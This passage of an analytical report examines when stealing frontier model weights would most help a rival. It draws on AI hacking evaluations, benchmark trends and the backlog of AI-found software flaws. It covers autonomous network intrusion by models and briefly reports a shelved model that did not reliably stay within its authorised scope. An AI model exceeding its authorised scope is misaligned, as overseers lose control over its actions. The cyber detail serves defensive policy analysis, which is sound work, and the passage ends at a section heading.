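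CAISI had help that a thief would lack. DeepSeek had published the weights for others to use, along with recommended settings. CAISI could also check its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, but a thief with an unreleased checkpoint would have no published scores to compare with. *How far behind are open models* notes that even companies whose business is hosting open-weight models sometimes run them with faults that are hard to detect. A thief may also have to write some of the missing software needed to run the model, and more of it if the developer built the model for chips the thief doesn't have. DeepSeek has had to adapt its own software to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

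Getting a stolen model running is ordinary work for engineers at a leading AI company, and China has several such companies. A reasonable guess is that a state with access to such engineers would need a few weeks. A state without them might need many months, or might never get the model's full performance.

### Armed forces and hacking units

Once a stolen model is running, it still has to be useful to someone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. The question is hard partly because the answer depends on what the models are used for.

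The Cipher Brief says armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Suppose they need three years from the day they get the model. A thief who steals the weights when the model crosses the threshold, at month 0, can use them in the field from month 36, and a rival who builds its own model by month 6 can use it from month 42. The thief still gains six months, but the other side has had three years to prepare a defence, and if that defence is ready by month 36, the window is zero.

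That calculation assumes that the army starts preparing only when the weights arrive. An army can do much of the preparation without the best model. It can build the data systems, settle the chain of authority and train its staff with a weaker model of its own, then replace that model with the stolen one. It would still have to test the stolen model, and commanders might reasonably distrust a model that an adversary had trained, but the switch could take months rather than years. Anthropic's claim that a regime could field new abilities in weeks is most plausible for an army that has already prepared. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any army has done so, but slow procurement in the past suggests that most haven't got far.

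A hacking unit, by contrast, can try a new model on a single target without rebuilding anything else. Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Attacks can also be cheap. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions for roughly $1,000 each.

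After breaking into a network, a spy agency still has to sort through what it steals, and a state that plans to disable a power grid has to learn how that grid works. A stolen model could help with both tasks, but both will probably take longer than the break-in. The one-month absorption lag in the worked example is therefore plausible for breaking into networks but probably too short for a planned attack on a country's infrastructure.

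## How smooth improvement can produce abrupt effects

The case for delaying a theft by a few months depends on an abrupt change in what a model's holder can do. General measures of AI progress show little abrupt change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. But a steady rise in a model's skill can still suddenly change what that skill achieves. This can happen when a task has many steps that must all succeed, when the holder has to beat an opponent, when the cost of an activity falls below its value, or when the model supplies the one thing the holder lacked.

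### Tasks with many steps

Taking control of a company's network can require dozens of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. The table shows the results for 32 steps.

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
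| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed, even though the improvement looks modest on a test of single steps.

How abrupt this is depends on how quickly the error rate falls. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of failed steps halves every four months. The chance of completing all 32 steps then climbs from 10 to 50 per cent in about seven months. With 100 steps, the climb starts about six months later but takes just as long, so adding steps delays the change without making it more abrupt. Seven months is short enough for the timing of a theft to matter. If a thief takes the weights six months before the model reaches 50 per cent, the stolen version completes only about 14 per cent of its attacks.

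A 14 per cent chance of success may be enough if the thief can keep trying. Five such attempts give about the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt at 50 per cent. The timing of the theft therefore matters most for operations that allow only one attempt, such as an attack on a target that would tighten its security after a failed attempt.

Real steps aren't independent, probably mainly because a model can notice a failure and try again. If it gets a second try at each step with the same odds, reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of finishing rises from 3 to 72 per cent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes one model building on progress made earlier by a different model, so a failed run may leave the next one with less to do. But when defenders are watching, every retry risks discovery, and the original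 calculation becomes more accurate.

Failures also cluster. Suppose a model understands the target network correctly in half its runs and completes every step in those runs, but misunderstands it in the other half and completes each step only 80 per cent of the time. Its average reliability per step is 90 per cent, yet it finishes about half its runs, rather than the 3 per cent expected if failures were independent. The difficulty may instead lie in a single step. A model that always completes 31 steps but completes the remaining one only 30 per cent of the time will finish 30 per cent of its runs, and only improvement on that step can raise the rate.

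### Contests with an opponent

Suppose an intruder needs 20 hours to take over a network, and the defenders need 12 hours to notice the intruder and respond. If better models shorten the attack by a steady 10 per cent a month, the defenders can still stop it after four months, when it takes 13.1 hours. After five months it takes 11.8 hours and succeeds.

The change is less sudden if the defenders' response time varies. If any time from six to 18 hours is equally likely, a 20-hour attack always fails, a 12-hour attack works half the time and a six-hour attack always works. An attack that gets 10 per cent faster each month takes about ten months to go from 18 hours to six. If the defenders' response also gets 10 per cent faster each month, the attack never overtakes it.

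One side in a contest can gain the lead because the other stops improving, and it can later lose that lead. A decisive threshold is therefore harder to locate in a contest than on a fixed task, because testing the model alone cannot reveal it. Finding and repairing software flaws is such a contest, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the finders are now ahead.

### Costs that fall below the value of an activity

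Software companies have long relied on the cost of attacks for protection. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the company, which makes the Firefox browser, never expected to remove every exploitable flaw. It aimed to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those would hesitate to use one on a minor target.

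Models are cutting that cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an experiment in which a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' data. The attack combined five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

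A steadily falling cost can have an abrupt effect. Suppose that breaking into a small company costs a criminal $40,000 in expert labour and earns $5,000, so nobody does it. If the cost halves every four months, the attack stays unprofitable for a year, and then every such company becomes worth attacking. In practice, some companies are worth far more to a criminal than others, so attacks would increase gradually as the cost fell. The effect is abrupt only where many targets have a similar value.

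This matters less for a state than for a criminal, because a state will already pay a great deal to get into a foreign ministry. Cheaper attacks let a state target thousands of systems it would previously have ignored, and use up valuable security flaws more readily. The thief's gain is real, but it grows with each fall in cost and doesn't depend much on the particular month of the theft.

### The removal of a last bottleneck

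When an activity needs several things at once, the scarcest one limits output. Improving the others achieves little until someone supplies the scarce one, and then output can rise very quickly.

Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox is a good example. Mozilla had tried for several years to find flaws by having language models read its code. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), early attempts with models such as GPT-4 showed promise but raised too many false alarms to be practical. A model can produce a plausible report of a flaw in seconds, but an engineer may need hours to find out that it is wrong, and Mozilla had no quick way to check. In 2026 it built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw. Mozilla could then run many searches in parallel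 and discard the reports that failed.

Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. In the Firefox effort, for example, over 100 people contributed code, and each flaw still needed a careful repair. Output therefore tends to jump, then level off at the pace the next bottleneck allows.

The bottleneck also depends on who holds the model. RAND is concerned with novices, who mainly lack skill, so a model that supplies it could change what they can do almost at once. A leading intelligence agency already has skilled hackers, but probably too few for everything it wants to do, so it would gain mostly by running more operations. A state with skilled hackers but few chips might gain little from the same weights.

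### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. If a modest general improvement can have an abrupt effect, comparing these two models ought to show it.

AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The average number of steps rose by 38 per cent, while the number of complete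 attacks went from none to three.

These results roughly match the calculation with independent steps. If each run ended at the first failed step, an average of 16 steps would mean that Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 95 per cent of the steps it tried, and an average of 22 would mean nearly 98 per cent for Mythos Preview. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview four or five. Both finished somewhat fewer, perhaps because some steps were much harder than others, but with only ten runs each, the shortfall could also be chance.

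Mythos Preview failed completely on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

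The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so they could keep retrying within their budget of 100 million tokens. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

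The Firefox comparison is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Counting flaws from all sources, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

This can't all be attributed to the model, because the new harness came into use between the two searches. Mozilla names better models and better techniques as the two main causes, but doesn't separate their effects. About 37 of April's fixes came from running other models in the same harness, compared with roughly 308 from Mythos Preview. This suggests that the model mattered a great deal, but Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did.

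Some of the flaws were also 15 or 20 years old. A new tool's first search covers all the flaws that earlier tools missed, so the total of 271 partly reflects how many had accumulated. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly severe, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox.

It is less clear whether the underlying improvement was smooth. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus uses a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch index. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had published no official score for the model at the time. Anthropic's own version of the index, calculated partly from internal tests, put the model well above the earlier trend.

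Hacking skill, measured separately, did not follow its old trend either. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend, but couldn't tell by how much because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks.

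So Mythos Preview is only a partial example of smooth improvement with an abrupt effect. Most likely, its hacking skill rose faster than its general ability, and the need to complete every step of an attack made the rise look even sharper. An index of general ability can therefore look unremarkable in the month when a model becomes much more valuable to steal.

Marcus also objects to METR's measure of task length. Its best-known version counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, and he argues that this gives no information about reliability. Because success rates multiply, a plan made up of five such tasks would succeed 3 per cent of the time, which supports his objection. But the multiplication also means that once reliability starts to improve, a model that almost always fails can become useful within months.

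### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps long before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply once the model had about 13 billion weights.

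Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An arithmetic problem usually earned a point only if every digit of the answer was right. A model's accuracy on each digit may improve gradually, but its chance of getting the whole answer right follows the same pⁿ curve as the 32-step attack. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

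Many jumps in performance seem to come from the scoring, but later work found some that don't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

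The scoring explanation is less reassuring about theft than it may sound. If a jump appears only because a test gives no credit for partial success, it will also appear in practice wherever partial success is worth nothing. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps doesn't control the network, although he may have copied some useful files on the way. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that steady progress can lie behind such a jump, but that doesn't make its consequences more gradual.

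### When benchmarks leap and the world changes slowly

The opposite also happens. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up. The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day when it could use OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory, which suggests that memory was one of the last bottlenecks.

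Very little in the economy changed that fast. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That measure doesn't count increased use by firms that already used AI, so it probably understates the change. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

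Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the best-known explanation. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people learn, organisations reorganise and laws change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

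Slow adoption smooths an abrupt effect by spreading it over many dates. Each company may change suddenly when it starts using a new model, but if thousands of companies start at different times over ten years, the economy changes gradually. A thief who steals a model for economic growth therefore has to wait for the same slow process at home, and the effect of a six-month delay to the theft will be hard to detect in that growth.

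The argument is strong for any threshold that requires many organisations to change, which includes most economic thresholds and many military ones. It is much weaker when one organisation, such as a hacking unit, can produce the effect by itself. An AI developer that uses its own model to speed up research is in a similar position, though it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

In hacking, slow adoption mostly hurts the defenders. A thief can start using a stolen model in one building, while the fixes it makes necessary have to reach hospitals, banks and power companies that install updates at very different speeds. In the version of the worked example where the rival needs 12 months to cross the threshold unaided, the window after a theft at the crossing lasts eight months if the defences are ready in month 9, and 11 months if slow updating delays them to month 12.

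## Whether capability jumps cluster at model releases

Most people learned of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners had already been using the model to find and fix software flaws. If capability rises inside the laboratory before release, a defender who plans security around the release calendar will act too late.

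### Three clocks

A model's capability rises from one checkpoint to the next as a laboratory trains it. The public gets that progress only on release days, so even smooth progress reaches customers in steps. Outside testing follows a third timeline, because testers may measure a model before its release, long afterwards or never.

A model's publication and release dates can be months apart. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI gives 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, a gap of 117 days. Outsiders were able to test o3 before its release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that it scored 75 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, in late 2024.

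The choice of clock changes where the jumps fall. Epoch counts o3's score of 147 on its capabilities index as a record set in April 2025. OpenAI had released o1, which scores just under 143, only three days before it published o3. If Epoch dated o3 by publication, the record would leap by more than four points in those three days, then rise by less than half a point until GPT-5 came out in August. (The o3 that customers got in April may have been better than the one OpenAI showed in December, which would make the real leap smaller.)

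The same problem arises with Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released two weeks apart. Google could hardly have made such a large leap in two weeks, so it must have been developing both models at the same time.

### What can cause a real jump

Release dates alone don't explain some jumps. One possible cause is a much larger training run. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, against 113 for the June 2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and no other model overtook it for 352 days. Much of that lead probably came from using far more computing power, though OpenAI has never published the details. But a larger training run doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI used over seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores three points lower.

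Progress during a large training run also tends to look less abrupt from inside, because a model usually gets better at predicting text gradually as it trains. An intruder who copies checkpoints along the way sees this gradual improvement, whereas the public later sees it as a single jump when the model is released.

A new training method can raise capability faster. The main example is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3 further, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. The frontier has advanced by roughly 15 points a year since mid-2024, and at that pace the same gain would take more than five months. A thief who took V3's weights but didn't know the method would not have got any of that gain.

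Part of that gain comes instead from more computation per answer, since reasoning models write much more before they reply. The amount is adjustable, and Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra on its own index at 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum effort. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores three points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can get this kind of jump, so a thief isn't limited to the effort level that the developer chose for its customers.

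The last cause is better software around the model, such as the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that the better result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. A thief who stole the weights without this software would at first have gotten a score closer to the lower one. But the thief could improve the software later, so stolen weights can become more useful without further training.

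### Testing the record scores

Public progress necessarily clusters on release days, because customers can use an improvement only once it is released. The useful test is whether the steps are larger than the time between them would explain. The null hypothesis is that a step's size depends only on the time since the last record.

The table lists the 13 records set after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024. The scores are from Epoch, as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how many points steady progress of 15 points a year would add in the same number of days.

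| New record | Date | Days since last record | Points gained | Points expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 84 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 55 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
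| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

In the first two rows, OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the record from 130.0 to 142.7 in 180 days, a gain of 12.7 points where steady progress would have given 7.4. Nothing comparable has happened since. Ten of the 11 later steps are under three points, and the other, GPT-5.5 Pro, is just over three.

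Epoch fits one trend to reasoning models, whose record rises by 14 points a year, and another to earlier kinds of model, whose record rose by six. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning trend was already 4.7 points above the older one. This gap is the best available estimate of the size of the jump, and it equals nearly four months of progress at the newer pace. Epoch also draws a band around each trend that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. o1-mini was still within the older trend's band, and only o1, three months later, scored clearly above it. Someone watching the scores at the time could reasonably have taken o1-mini's gain for noise.

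Taken literally, the null hypothesis doesn't fit the later steps well either. The gain was two points after the longest wait, 104 days, and slightly more after the shortest, 16 days. For the 11 records after o1, the correlation between days waited and points gained is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases.

The steps are too small to measure reliably, so their unevenness doesn't show that progress came in bursts. Epoch's 90 per cent range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, while the average step after o1 is 1.8 points. Overestimating one model makes its step look too large and the next one too small, and the later steps do tend to alternate between large and small. Several records are also "Pro" versions, so their scores partly reflect how much computation OpenAI was willing to sell per answer.

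Comparing each score with the trend line is safer than comparing it with the previous record. All 13 records fall within Epoch's band for reasoning models, though this is partly because Epoch fitted the line to them. Astra is a fairer test because it came out just after Epoch collected its data. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September 2026, and Lee puts Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

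The public record since mid-2024 contains one clear jump in general ability, which came with a new training method. The releases after that jump look like points on a fairly smooth upward line.

### What the index can miss

As of June 2026, Epoch counts 17 models that have taken the lead since GPT-4, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. With so few records, one more jump like o1's would change the pattern considerably.

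Published scores also change, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. In its June comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, recalculation had put Fable 5 ahead, so one of the records in the table was not a record three months earlier. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, but no method can do much to distinguish scores this close.

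Restricted models either are missing or, like Mythos Preview, have no score, so the models most likely to be near a decisive threshold are also the most likely to be absent from the public trend.

An average over many skills can also hide a jump in one of them. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra's hacking ability rose much faster than its overall score. OpenAI calls Astra a "significant jump in cyber capabilities" and reports that it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model at hacking, scored 78.5 per cent. The gap was smaller on a test of operating a computer, where Astra scored 72.6 per cent and Sol 65.7 per cent. Because Astra's ExploitBench score was perfect, the test can't measure how much further its ability extends.

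The release looks somewhat different on another index. In the September ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra only tied with Fable 5.1 but scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are legitimate, since the first measures how much the industry's best model improved and the second measures how much OpenAI's did.

An intruder is usually inside one company, so that company's capability jumps are often more relevant to theft than the industry's. A single company's public jumps are larger and more irregular, since rivals release models in between its own releases. Anthropic's best public score rose by 4.7 points in the 12 days between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 beat the industry record by less than one point. Google's best score rose from 157 at the start of September 2026 to 166 by 23 October, a gain that would take the industry as a whole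 about seven months. Re-estimation may account for a point or two of that rise. Google had mostly released its smaller Flash models during the summer, so it probably had a better model internally well before customers saw it.

### Whether jumps come near thresholds

Jumps matter most to the argument about timing if they carry a model across a decisive threshold. With Astra, OpenAI announced both a large improvement in hacking and the crossing of its own highest danger level for that skill. Astra may not be an example of such a jump, however, because two habits of developers would make jumps and crossings appear together even if progress in the laboratory were perfectly smooth.

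Developers do much of their formal testing for dangerous abilities when they prepare a model for launch. A threshold crossing is then dated to the launch, although a checkpoint from two months earlier might have passed the same test. Releases are also so frequent that a crossing near one is weak evidence that the two are linked. A typical lead lasts seven weeks, so every day in it is within three and a half weeks of a change of leader, and almost any crossing will fall "around" a record release.

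Second, developers hold back models that they consider dangerous. Progress continues internally, so the next public jump includes the gains that were held back. Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 fit this pattern well. After restricting Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to everyone, and each improved on the last by less than two points. Fable 5 then raised the score by 4.7 points. Mythos Preview has no public score, so outsiders can't tell how much of that jump Anthropic had already made by April, but it was probably a good deal.

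The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That is a behavioural problem and doesn't show that the model had crossed a new threshold, but the effect on the public series is the same. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, but the next Astra available to customers was GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in late November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A comparison of public Astra versions therefore treats two steps in development as one.

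Developers can also withhold a single skill. Mowshowitz reports that when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said the model's ability to attack computer systems was "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". OpenAI instead offers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both choices widen the gap between the hacking capabilities available to the public and those a thief could find inside the company.

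A real link between jumps and thresholds is still possible. A developer that concentrates its training on hacking may improve that skill abruptly and so cross a hacking threshold. A new general method could carry a model across several thresholds at once, as reasoning might have done if models had been close to any in 2024. But far too few thresholds have been crossed to test this, and the public dates of those crossings are unreliable for the reasons above. There is no evidence in the record that general progress speeds up near a threshold.

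### What the thief can reach

A state that steals weights wants the strongest checkpoint it can get, whether or not the developer sells it. The Cipher Brief's article argues that developers' internal models, including specialised ones that help with AI research, pose a greater risk to American interests than the public models that get the attention. Some of these internal models may never be released.

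Release still matters to a thief without lasting access. Once a company sells a model, it has to run copies on many machines to serve its customers, which probably gives an outsider more places to attack. A thief also learns from the launch that the model is worth having, though an intruder who can read the company's test results can learn this earlier.

If the best checkpoint improves by 15 points a year, a month's delay sets that intruder back about 1.25 points of general ability in most months. A change of training method matters more. If the change is as large as the 4.7-point gap between Epoch's two trends, an intruder who copied a model just before it instead of just after would have lost nearly four months of progress. A defender would therefore do better to watch for new training methods and sharp rises in a dangerous skill than for the next launch.

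A developer that strengthens its security only for the launch leaves the model exposed between the threshold crossing and the release, when stealing it would help a rival most. In the worked example, the model crosses the threshold in the laboratory at month 0 and the developer releases it at month 3. Without a theft, the rival has its own model at month 6 and can use it from month 7, because absorption takes a month. If the rival steals the weights at the crossing, it can use them from month 1, six months sooner. If it steals them on release day, it can use them from month 4, only three months sooner.

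## Finding software flaws faster than they are fixed

Hacking is the best-documented candidate for a decisive threshold, because AI developers and software companies publish counts of the flaws that models find. A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a model that finds them helps both. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they work out how, while a defender has to get it fixed on every machine that runs the program.

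A model therefore crosses the threshold for a given piece of software when attackers using the model would find usable flaws faster than defenders find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. The same model can be past the threshold for one program and well short of it for another. Defenders can also bring the model back below the threshold for a program by speeding up their repairs.

The danger depends on more than how fast flaws are found and fixed, because each flaw stays usable until someone fixes it. An attacker who found hundreds of flaws in the spring may find almost none in the summer and still be able to use most of the earlier ones.

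### A backlog of 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. A new model lets an attacker find a random 60 of them. Defenders with the same model find their own random 60 but can fix only ten a month. Since the attacker knows 60 per cent of all the flaws, each month's ten fixes remove six of the attacker's on average. The attacker has 60 usable flaws at month 0, 42 at month 3 and 24 at month 6. By then the defenders have fixed everything they found, and the remaining 24 stay usable until the defenders search again with a better model or a different method.

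The same numbers apply to a thief who gets the model late. If the thief gets it at month 3, when the program has 70 flaws left, and finds 60 per cent of them, the thief has 42. If the thief gets it at month 6, the number falls to 24.

In this calculation, the two sides find 36 of the same flaws, the number expected by chance. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can still use if the overlap is smaller or larger. The overlap must be at least 20, because each side finds 60 of the 100 flaws.

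| Flaws found by both sides | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 36 | 60 | 42 | 24 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The real overlap is probably greater than chance would produce, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If each side finds 90 per cent of the 50 easiest flaws and 30 per cent of the 50 hardest, each still finds 60, but they share about 45. The attacker then has 15 usable flaws at month 6 instead of 24. Two sides that use the same model in the same way would overlap even more, so defenders gain most from searching with the model that the attacker has.

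Slow installation helps the attacker because old flaws stay usable and each published fix shows where a flaw was. Suppose attackers can turn a fix into an attack immediately, and a hospital installs every fix two months after its release. If the attacker and the defenders have found 36 flaws in common, each month's ten fixes reveal four flaws that the attacker hadn't found. The number usable against the hospital rises from 60 to 68 by month 2 and doesn't fall to 24 until month 8.

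### Where the work queues

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of how fast defenders can work. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected organisations repair important software with Claude Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. Anthropic also searched open-source projects for flaws. Anyone may read and reuse the code of these projects, and volunteers often run them.

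The model produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate and judges how serious it is. Anthropic reports the confirmed flaws to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project's code. The maintainers write and release a fix, and users install it.

The table compares the May figures with the 2 November counts from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The May count of candidates comes from Anthropic, and the other two May counts come from the security site Openwall (2026), which quoted the dashboard at the time.

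| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In just over five months, the number of candidates grew by almost 15,000 and the number of fixes by 532, or about 28 new candidates for every fix. The backlog of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. They may well get faster, though, since many of the reports are recent.

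The first queue is of candidate flaws waiting to be checked. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17 per cent of the total. In October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves.

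Anthropic had reported to maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed as real. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity. Part of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

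The third queue is of reported flaws waiting for maintainers to fix them. By November, maintainers had responded to 71 per cent of the reports but fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws. The rate was slightly higher for serious flaws, those rated high or critical. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, or 14 per cent. Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, and so leaves out the slowest.

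Nobody has published a count of how many users install the fixes, which is the last stage. Anthropic's dashboard records when maintainers release a fix but not whether users install it. Until they do, attackers can still exploit the flaw against them.

### Companies that fix their own code

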